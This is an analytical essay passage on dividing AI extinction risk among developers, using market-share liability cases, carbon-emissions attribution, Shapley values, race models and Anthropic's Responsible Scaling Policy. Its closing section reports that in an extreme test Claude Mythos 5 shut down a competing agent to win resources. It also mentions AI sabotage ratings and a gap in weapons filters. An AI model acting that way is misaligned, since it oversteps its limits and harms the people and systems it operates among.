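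The excess is negligible at low levels of risk but becomes serious at high ones. If the total risk is 50%, each of five equal companies has a risk of 12.9%, and these add up to nearly 65%. Counting only the catastrophe that happens first removes the excess, so each equal company's share is exactly a fifth of the total. If the companies are unequal but their risks are steady over time, each one's fraction of the total is −ln(1 − p), where p is its own risk, divided by the sum of that quantity for all five.

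The hazards are probably not independent, though. Developers use similar training methods and read the same research, so a flaw that makes one company's system uncontrollable may well be present in the others. If five companies each put the risk from their own system at 10%, the total risk is 41% when the hazards are independent, 10% when all five systems would fail in the same futures, and 50% when no two ever would. Readers therefore can't calculate the total from the companies' own estimates alone, even if every company publishes the same number.

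### Market shares in court

Judges have had to divide responsibility for harm among companies without knowing which one caused it. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, concerned DES, a synthetic oestrogen that women took during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. The drug could cause cancer in their daughters ten or more years later. Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, developed a bladder tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. Normally she would have lost, because an injured person has to show that the defendant caused the injury.

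Her lawyers relied on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards another man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could clear himself. But one of those two hunters had certainly fired the shot. In her case there were 200 manufacturers, and only five were involved in the appeal, so there was a real possibility that none of the five had made the pills.

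The judges decided to use market shares instead. If the companies in the case had together sold a substantial share of the DES, each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question. Sindell asked for $1 million, so a company with 10% of the market would owe $100,000 if she won the full amount. One manufacturer had already gotten out of the case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

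Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. A company with a tenth of the market does have a 90% chance of being innocent in any one case. The majority answered that each company's liability would roughly match the harm its own product had done. That is persuasive when there are many victims. If 1,000 women sue, a company that pays a tenth of every award pays about as much in total as it would have owed to the hundred or so women it injured. Extinction could happen only once, so the errors would not average out.

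The rule also depended on the companies using an identical formula, which made each company's DES equally dangerous and sales a fair stand-in for harm. AI systems differ in how dangerous they are, and dividing the risk by market share would ignore those differences. If company C's market share matched its 20% chance of being first, it would carry 20% of the risk instead of 12%.

An older case that the California judges declined to follow may be closer to AI. In *Hall v. Du Pont*, blasting caps had injured children, and the defendants were six companies that made up nearly the whole American industry. A federal court reasoned that the companies controlled the risk jointly, because they followed a common safety standard and left some of the safety work to their trade association. Under this theory, each company could be liable for every injury. The California judges refused to extend it to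 200 drug manufacturers. They added that the government largely dictated how drug companies tested and labelled their products, so it would be unfair to blame a company for following the industry's standards.

Neither reason helps the leading AI developers much. There are about as many of them as there were makers of blasting caps. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the rules they follow are voluntary and that binding law is a patchwork, so they could hardly argue that the state had set their safety standards. Unlike the makers of blasting caps, they have no trade association that does their safety work for them. If a court nevertheless treated the two groups alike, it would not divide the risk, and each company could be answerable for the full 10%.

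### Tracing carbon to its producers

Climate change is a precedent closer in scale to AI risk. Governments had usually divided responsibility for it among countries, but Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, divided emissions among the producers of fossil fuels and cement. He collected the production records of 90 large producers, the earliest from 1854, and calculated how much carbon their products contained. He then subtracted the carbon that ends up in products such as plastics and lubricants, and added the gas that companies burn off or leak. The total was equivalent to 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010. Chevron accounted for 3.52% of the world total, ExxonMobil for 3.22% and Saudi Aramco for 3.17%. Carbon Majors, the database that grew out of this work,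 now covers 180 producers and 69% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement.

Heede left 37% of the emissions unassigned, and people who divide AI risk could do the same. If the five leading developers accounted for only 63% of the danger, an equal split would give each of them 1.26 percentage points, or about 105 million expected deaths, instead of 2 points. Heede also assigned a company's past emissions to whoever later bought it. By that rule, SpaceX takes on whatever share xAI had before the acquisition.

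AI developers can't claim that they didn't know about the risk, because their own executives have warned of it. Rich countries made that claim about climate change, arguing that they weren't responsible for emissions before 1990. Heede answers that scientists had been publishing warnings since the 1960s.

Heede could measure every company's contribution in the same unit, which nobody can do for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Chevron's oil warms the planet as much as a tonne from anyone else's, so he could add up the tonnes and divide. He was also counting gas that was already in the air. The judges in *Sindell* started from an injury that had happened and sales that had taken place, though they admitted that nobody could work out the exact market shares so many years later. Extinction risk has no such records, so the shares come from forecasts about machines that don't exist yet.

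### Thefts, copies and suppliers

Even with perfect forecasts, some catastrophes would not belong clearly to one company. Suppose 0.4 of company C's 1.2 points comes from the chance that thieves steal its model and use it to kill everyone. By analogy with Heede's method, C would keep those points, because he attributes emissions to the company that extracted the oil even though somebody else burned it. Someone who cares more about who gave the fatal order would move them to the thieves and leave C with 0.8. The shares add up to 10% either way, but counting the 0.4 points against both C and the thieves would raise the sum to 10.4%.

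Copied methods are harder still, because the original developer may never learn that it helped. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that distillation can bring in money for Anthropic, which has been trying to limit the practice. A split by revenue would then raise Anthropic's share when a rival copies Claude, while the source share would attribute any resulting catastrophe to the rival alone. The judges in *Sindell* were wary of blaming companies for imitation. They wrote that manufacturers routinely learn from one another, and that treating this as joint wrongdoing would make almost any company liable for the faults of its whole industry.

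Two companies' systems might also be deadly only in combination. For example, A's system might design an attack on power stations, and B's system, which runs them, might carry it out. If this adds 1 point to the total risk, that point doesn't fit the definition of a source share, because neither system would have caused the catastrophe alone. Assigning the full point to each company would count the deaths twice. Half a point each seems fair, and the Shapley value gives the same split. It averages each party's added effect over every order in which the parties could join.

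A division of the risk could also include the companies that supply the chips and the money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists Anthropic's largest commitments as about $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic, and its investors include Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Epoch AI counts rented compute towards the developer that uses it. Counting it towards the owner would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with very little, since they rent nearly all of theirs.

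If suppliers took over a fifth of the risk, the company's share in the worked example would fall from 166 million expected deaths to 133 million, and each employee's from 33,200 to 26,560. The alternative is to keep separate accounts for developers, suppliers and investors, each adding up to the full 10%. Climate researchers already do something similar. They can count the same tonne of emissions in one account for the country that burns the fuel and in another for the company that extracts it, so adding the two accounts together would double-count it.

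Governments could also be assigned a share of the risk, since they can license, subsidise or forbid the work. Heede attributed about a third of his 914 billion tonnes of emissions to states, but those states had mined and drilled for the fuel themselves, whereas most governments only permit AI development. In the ratings that Saeri and colleagues use, 272 experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing AI's risks. These ratings can't be turned into percentages of the expected deaths, because responsibility for dealing with a danger is different from having caused it.

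## What the risk would be without one company

The difference a company makes to extinction risk is the total risk with the company minus the total risk if it closed. Dividing a 10% risk among companies by their size, or by how likely each is to be the source, doesn't show this difference.

Suppose a new industry has only three companies, A, B and C. If only one of them developed AI, the risk of extinction would be 4% for A, 4% for B and 1% for C. A and B together would pose a 9% risk, one percentage point more than the sum of their separate risks, because they would race each other and cut corners. C is too small to make the others hurry, so it would add only its own one percentage point to their risk. The risk would therefore be 5% with A and C, 5% with B and C, and 10% with all three.

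The total risk is 10%. It would be 5% without A, 5% without B and 9% without C, so the companies make differences of 5, 5 and 1 points. These add up to 11 points because the race between A and B adds 1 point of risk that would disappear if either of them left, and that point is counted twice. In expected deaths, the three companies' figures add up to 913 million, although the industry accounts for only 830 million. Each figure is correct for one company closing by itself, but the figures can't be added. Closing both A and B, for example, would lower the risk by 9 points, not 10.

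Suppose C develops a safety test and persuades A and B to use it, which makes their race less dangerous. The total risk with all three companies falls to 8%, and the other numbers stay the same. C's difference made is now 8 − 9, or −1 point. C still poses some danger of its own, but closing it would add 83 million expected deaths. When employees say their company makes the world safer, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says of Anthropic, they are claiming that its difference made is negative.

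C's work also makes its rivals look safer, although neither has become any safer when it operates alone. A's difference made falls from 5 points to 3, because closing A would now lower the risk from 8% to 5%, and B's falls in the same way. The three differences (3, 3 and −1) now add up to 5 points, well below the total risk of 8%.

### When removing any one company changes nothing

The gap can be much wider. Suppose that all three companies are on course to build the same dangerous system, with the same flaw, so that the risk of extinction is 10% whether one, two or all three of them operate. Closing any one company changes nothing because the other two carry on. Each company therefore makes a difference of zero, yet the industry accounts for 830 million expected deaths. This is *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

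*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) describes how developers can have a reason to deploy dangerous AI even if they would never have done it alone. If many developers each believe that others will deploy enough of it to destroy humanity anyway, each has a reason to go ahead, because they would lose something by giving up the work and wouldn't save anyone.

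Complete overdetermination is a strong assumption, though. If the risk is 10% with three companies and 9.9% with any two, each company adds 0.1 percentage points, or 8.3 million expected deaths. For a company to add fewer than Shlegeris's figure of a million, the risk without it would have to be at least 9.988%. Few people who argue that "someone else would do it" can be that sure another company would create almost all of the same risk.

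### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, gives shares that always add up to the total. The calculation treats the companies as entering the industry one at a time. Each company's share is the change in total risk when it enters, averaged over every possible order of entry. Three companies can enter in six orders. With the original numbers, before C's safety work, the companies add the following points.

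| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The extra point from the race goes to whichever of A and B enters later. Each enters later in half of the orders, so each gets half a point, and the total is 10.

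C's safety work lowers the risk by 2 points, but only when all three companies are present, so the last company to enter adds 2 points less than before. Each company is last in two of the six orders. Each average therefore falls by two-thirds of a point, leaving A and B with 3.83 points each and C with 0.33. For C, the calculation can be written out like this:

> C's Shapley value = ⅓ × (risk of C alone) + ⅙ × (change when C joins A) + ⅙ × (change when C joins B) + ⅓ × (change when C joins A and B)
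>
> = ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓

If any one company alone would create the full 10% risk, the first to enter adds 10 percentage points and the other two add nothing. Each company enters first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3.33 percentage points.

| | Total risk | Difference made (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 5, 5, 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 1 |
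| C's safety work included | 8% | 3, 3, −1 | 3.83, 3.83, 0.33 |
| Any one company is enough | 10% | 0, 0, 0 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |

In the middle row, the two measures have opposite signs. C's Shapley value is 28 million expected deaths, or about 5,500 per employee if C has 5,000 employees. Its difference made is 83 million deaths avoided, or 16,600 per employee. Both results are calculated correctly from the same seven estimates of risk.

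They differ because the Shapley value gives most of its weight to orders of entry that didn't happen. In two of the six orders, C joins an industry that already contains A and B, and lowers the risk by a point. In the other four, C enters before at least one of them, when there is no race yet for it to make safer, and raises the risk by a point. On average, C adds slightly to the risk.

C also gets only a third of the credit for its own safety work. The 2-point reduction needs all three companies, since without A and B there would be no race for C to calm, so they share the credit equally. That seems generous to A and B, which created the danger. C's Shapley value would reach zero only if C brought the total risk down to 7%, which is 2 points below the risk without it.

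### Should anyone use the Shapley value?

In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) argues that people should judge their impact by Shapley values instead of by counterfactuals, his word for the difference made. In his example, ten people each copy a harmful AI model, GPT-2, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage. If the damage is 10 million units, the difference each person made is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, but each person's Shapley value is one million units.

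Four properties determine the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, and parties with identical effects get identical shares. If the total has two separate parts, dividing each part and adding the results gives the same answer as dividing the whole. A party that never changes anything gets nothing. The last property can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere thinks it can. An equal split satisfies those three, but it would assign a harmless company as much risk as a dangerous one.

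His better argument is about what happens when everyone follows the same rule. Twenty people can either join one project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them is missing, or each carry out a separate project worth 10. Someone who goes by the difference they make counts 100 units for joining and 10 for working alone, so they join. If all twenty reason this way, they produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. The Shapley value of joining is only 5, so people who go by it choose the separate projects.

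The same reasoning applies to risk. When any one company is enough to create the full risk, a company that considers only the difference it makes sees no reason to stop. If each company instead held itself responsible for 3.33 percentage points of the risk, or 277 million expected deaths, all three might stop, and the risk would disappear.

David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about cooperation, but a commenter disagreed. Suppose three teams could each try to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Success is worth 8 units however many teams achieve it, and each attempt costs 2. If two teams try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the average result is 75% × 8 − 4, or 2 units. Adding the third team raises the chance to 87.5% but lowers the average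 result to 1 unit. Each team's Shapley value is still positive, at a third of a unit, so all three go ahead if they decide by Shapley value. A team that knows the other two are committed would do better to consider the difference it would make, which is −1 unit, and stay out.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive Shapley value only means that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a sensible team would also compare taking part with its other options. That is a fair correction, but it makes no difference if the team's best alternative is to do nothing.

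As a compromise, the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested using the Shapley value while the other parties' decisions are still "live", and Manheim accepts this. If A and B will carry on whatever C does, and C closes because its Shapley value is positive, the total risk rises from 8% to 9%, which nobody worried about extinction should want. If A and B are still deciding, C's decision may affect theirs, and simply comparing 8% with 9% leaves this out. But a more careful estimate of the difference C makes could include what A and B would do after C closed. So the objection is partly to bad estimates of counterfactuals rather than to counterfactuals themselves.

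Dividing the risk fairly and deciding what to do can call for different figures. People splitting a bill, such as the cost of a compensation fund, need shares that add up to the total, which the Shapley value provides. C's board doesn't need its figure to add up with anyone else's when it decides whether to close the company.

The division also depends on who counts as one party, as Sempere shows with government agencies. Suppose A and B merge and still pose 9% together. There are then only two orders of entry, and C adds a point when it is first and removes one when it is second. Its Shapley value therefore falls from 0.33 to zero, even though its own behavior hasn't changed. If C instead splits in two in the case where any one company is enough, each of the four companies is assigned 2.5 points, so C's two halves get 5 points in total, up from 3.33 for C alone. *Shapley values II* (Sempere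 2020) collects further puzzles with ambiguous or unintuitive results.

Shapley values are also harder to calculate in practice. Calculating the difference one company makes requires two estimates of total risk, one with the company and one without it. Calculating Shapley values for ten companies requires an estimate for every possible combination of them, which is 1,023 estimates, nearly all for combinations that have never existed as an industry.

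### How close a company came to being decisive

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, approach overdetermination differently. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one party. If the smallest such number is N, that party's degree of responsibility is:

> degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, every supporter was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each supporter's degree is one-sixth. The degrees have no fixed total, since they sum to 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one.

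If any one of three companies would be enough to cause extinction, two would have to vanish before extinction depended on the third. Each company's degree of responsibility is therefore one-third, the same as its Shapley value. The two measures differ when one cause takes effect first. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is one-half, because Billy's throw would have to be removed before the bottle's breaking depended on hers, while Billy's is zero because his rock never hit the bottle.

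Suppose company A's system kills everyone on Monday, and company B's would have done so on Tuesday. A is the source of the whole catastrophe, but neither company makes a difference to whether people survive the week. The Shapley value is one-half for each company, since either system was enough, while the degree of responsibility is one-half for A and zero for B. Which of these seems right probably depends on how much weight one gives to the fact that B's system was also about to kill everyone.

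All of that assumes the facts are known. For people acting under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they consider possible. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one-tenth.

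In the worked example with a 10% total risk, the company's own system kills everyone in 2% of possible futures. Suppose that in half of those futures, exactly one rival's system would have done the same soon afterwards. The company's degree of blame is then 1% × 1 + 1% × ½, or 1.5%. Multiplying this by the world's population gives 125 million deaths, down from a source share of 166 million. The rival's presence reduces the company's figure but doesn't eliminate it, which roughly matches a common view of the excuse that someone else would have done it.

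Chockler and Halpern don't offer this as a measure of moral guilt. Their definitions leave out a person's intentions and the available alternatives. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging his decision to drop the bombs also requires looking at what else he could have done.

### One more competitor in a race

The extra point from racing in the three-company example was an assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives such an effect from the incentives of competing teams. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity (e) measures how much each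 team would mind a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is extra danger in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of them, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

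> safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)
>
> probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives a safety level above 1, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With μ and e both set to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. Adding the third team therefore raises the probability by 17 percentage points. Its source share is 22 points because it causes a third of the disasters, but without it, another team would have won and caused some of them anyway. The fifth team has a source share of 16 points but raises the probability by only 5.

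More teams also mean more danger when everyone's capability is public, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own. With capability private and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if μ is 6, where skill matters much more than recklessness. Only weak teams gamble when μ is 6, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. In this model, an extra company could therefore lower the risk just by being good enough to beat a weak team that gambles, even if it did no safety work for others.

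Armstrong and colleagues assume that any lead, however small, guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because competitors compete less if they learn they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners if they learn they are close.

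In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates the risk from a race in which each AI lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize but leaves everyone less time to learn how to keep AI safe. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe with three racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then calculates the probability for other numbers of labs. Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, which is broader than extinction. The equations imply that a lab without rivals would move as slowly as an industry under a common rule, which gives the first row below.

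| Number of labs | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the newest lab | Each lab's source share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 47 points | 27 points |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 22 points | 25 points |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 6 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 0 points | 16 points |

From the second lab onwards, all the added risk comes from labs speeding up, because Gan scales the danger so that an extra lab adds none if nobody changes pace. The fifth lab makes no difference because the first four are already going as fast as the model allows. The 75% is an input, so the levels in the table are worth little as forecasts, but the pattern is more useful. A company can add a lot of risk by joining a small field, because of how its rivals react, but may add hardly any by joining a crowded one, even though its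 own system is about as likely as anyone's to be the fatal one.

A company that stays behind the leader could still affect the risk through such reactions. In the two-firm model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), disaster risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so a follower adds no danger directly. But the frontier always goes at least as far with two firms as with one. An experiment offers some support for the idea that position in the race affects caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize, though winners who had played unsafely risked a setback. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Playing for a small prize is very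 different from running an AI company, but if the result carries over, a careful company that takes the lead could make the companies behind it more reckless.

### Where the people, chips and money would go

When a company closes, the resources it was using remain available to others. *Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given company or person did not, and it can reduce a difference made to zero. In the original three-company example, C adds 1 point. If others would take over 80% of its work, at the same level of danger, C's difference made is 0.2 points, or 16.6 million expected deaths. If C's engineers all moved to A and B and added 1.5 points there, C's difference made would be −0.5 points. Anthropic relies on a related comparison with rivals when it weighs its own risk.

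If a real company closed, others could easily reuse much of its equipment. If Anthropic closed, for example, Google and SpaceX could switch some of the chips they rent to it over to their own models. Other companies would also want to hire its staff, although people who chose Anthropic for its safety work might refuse to join a less careful rival, and a few might leave the industry.

Economic models differ on what happens to a company's resources when it closes. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power disappears with it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed, so fewer firms means larger ones. It still finds that having more firms raises the risk, because each firm then puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed and a smaller one into safety. So even if rivals inherited everything a company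 had, its closure could make the race safer. This would not hold if its staff and investors founded a new company, since the number of competitors would be the same.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a threshold, firms race even though reaching superhuman AI has a negative expected value for them. The reason is again overdetermination. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

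A company also has alternatives besides closing. A commenter on LessWrong's *On extinction risk over time and AI* agrees that if one lab stopped, others would probably build the technology instead. But he points out that the argument usually ends there, treating coordination among all the capable developers as infeasible. A company could use its money and reputation to campaign for a pause, and its effect on the risk might look much worse compared with that than compared with the company not existing.

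### Bringing the danger forward

A company can raise the risk even if it never builds the fatal system, by causing that system to arrive sooner. Gan estimates that at racing speed in the 75% calibration, one more month of delay for the whole industry would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2.2 percentage points. When the starting risk is 25%, the reduction is about 1.3 points. If every catastrophe meant extinction, those reductions would prevent roughly 180 million and 107 million expected deaths, so a company that sped up everyone by a week could easily account for more than a million.

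These figures depend on people learning something useful in the extra time. Slower development gives safety research longer to work before each new level of capability, but it also means more months with dangerous systems running. If Gan assumes no safety learning, delay raises the risk. When the whole transition takes nine months instead of eighteen, each extra month of exposure is more dangerous, and a month of delay at racing speed is worth only a little over half as much. People who think safety research needs access to the most advanced models will expect less benefit from a delay that also holds back those models.

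Companies can also slow each other down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. When they wait, the pioneer takes risks that its competitors then avoid.

### Changing what the others do

A company's largest effect may be on the rules that everyone follows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject.

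Whether such calls can work without a law depends on how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that can each change speed at any time, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If the danger from exceeding that level is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each firm does better by holding back even when its rival doesn't. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A company's example or its chief executive's speeches could matter most in this middle range. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models from each other, so a company's openness about its internal systems could also count toward the difference it makes.

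A company that slows down to set an example may not reduce the risk much. In Gan's model of three labs, if one slows almost to a halt, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. If the commercial prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that if one firm credibly commits to caution, the others should slow down too.

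Norms about safety have different effects from norms about speed. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such an agreement raised every lab's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would feel able to race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. When safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. If faster racing cancelled a similar share of the benefit from company C's safety work, which removed 2 points of risk, it would add back about 0.6 points, and the company's difference made would be −0.4 instead of −1. It is too early to check such predictions against experience. The *International AI Safety Report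 2026* finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

A binding limit on speed would reduce the risk far more, to 6% in Gan's calibration, however many labs there are. The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk by making the others race. To offset that, it would have to raise the chance of a binding limit by about 32 points, which would be hard for one company to do by lobbying. A fourth lab adds only 6 points of risk, so it would need to raise the chance by 8.

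## How companies weigh their own risk against their rivals'

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, mostly held the company to the same standard whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that will "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment concerns *absolute risk*, the risk a company's systems pose regardless of what other companies do. If Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough, it generally had to hold the model back. From October 2024, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

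Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to keep risk at an acceptable level altogether. Anthropic now keeps one list of precautions that it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of stricter precautions that it thinks the whole industry needs. It won't commit to following the stricter list if its rivals don't.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and such ambiguous results were a weak argument for others to act. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research organisation,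 had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the strict safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The main argument is about collective action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, has defended the change to the policy on the same grounds. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In early November 2026, the company was considering another update, meant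 to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### When Anthropic may point to its rivals

Version 3.4 defines *marginal risk analysis* as the argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's risk is unavoidable only if nothing Anthropic does could change it, and some of that risk may come from rivals reacting to Anthropic. The third lab in Li Gan's model adds risk only by making the others speed up, so it would report a marginal risk of zero if it took their pace as given.

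Anthropic has to do extra work if it decides that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Its Risk Report, a public assessment due every three to six months, must then cover four more things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or building better ones
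- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A company that blames its rivals for the danger has to show that it tried to get someone to restrain them.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Even then, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

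Anthropic also has to analyse the absolute risk that each threat still poses after its precautions, whether or not it mentions its rivals. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution to risk looks small.

### What the Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, dealt mainly with the model Claude Opus 4.6 and rated each of four dangers.

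| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It had rated the absolute risks as low, so its conclusion did not depend on rivals being worse. It expected its section on the benefits of its work to matter more "if and when risks rise".

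Anthropic did add the caveat that its work may speed up other companies. They can train on Claude's outputs, pick up leaked methods, or benefit from the investment and chip production that Anthropic's success encourages, and they may then build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic couldn't say whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk, so the four ratings leave this effect out. If a company's rivals react strongly to it, such ratings could omit most of its effect on the overall risk.

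The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), raised the rating for misalignment, which replaced the sabotage category, to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia attributes the rise to how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in deliberately extreme tests. In one test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, because Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous requests. Neither rating rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the 186-page report, so Anthropic still did not have to justify a high absolute risk by pointing to its rivals.

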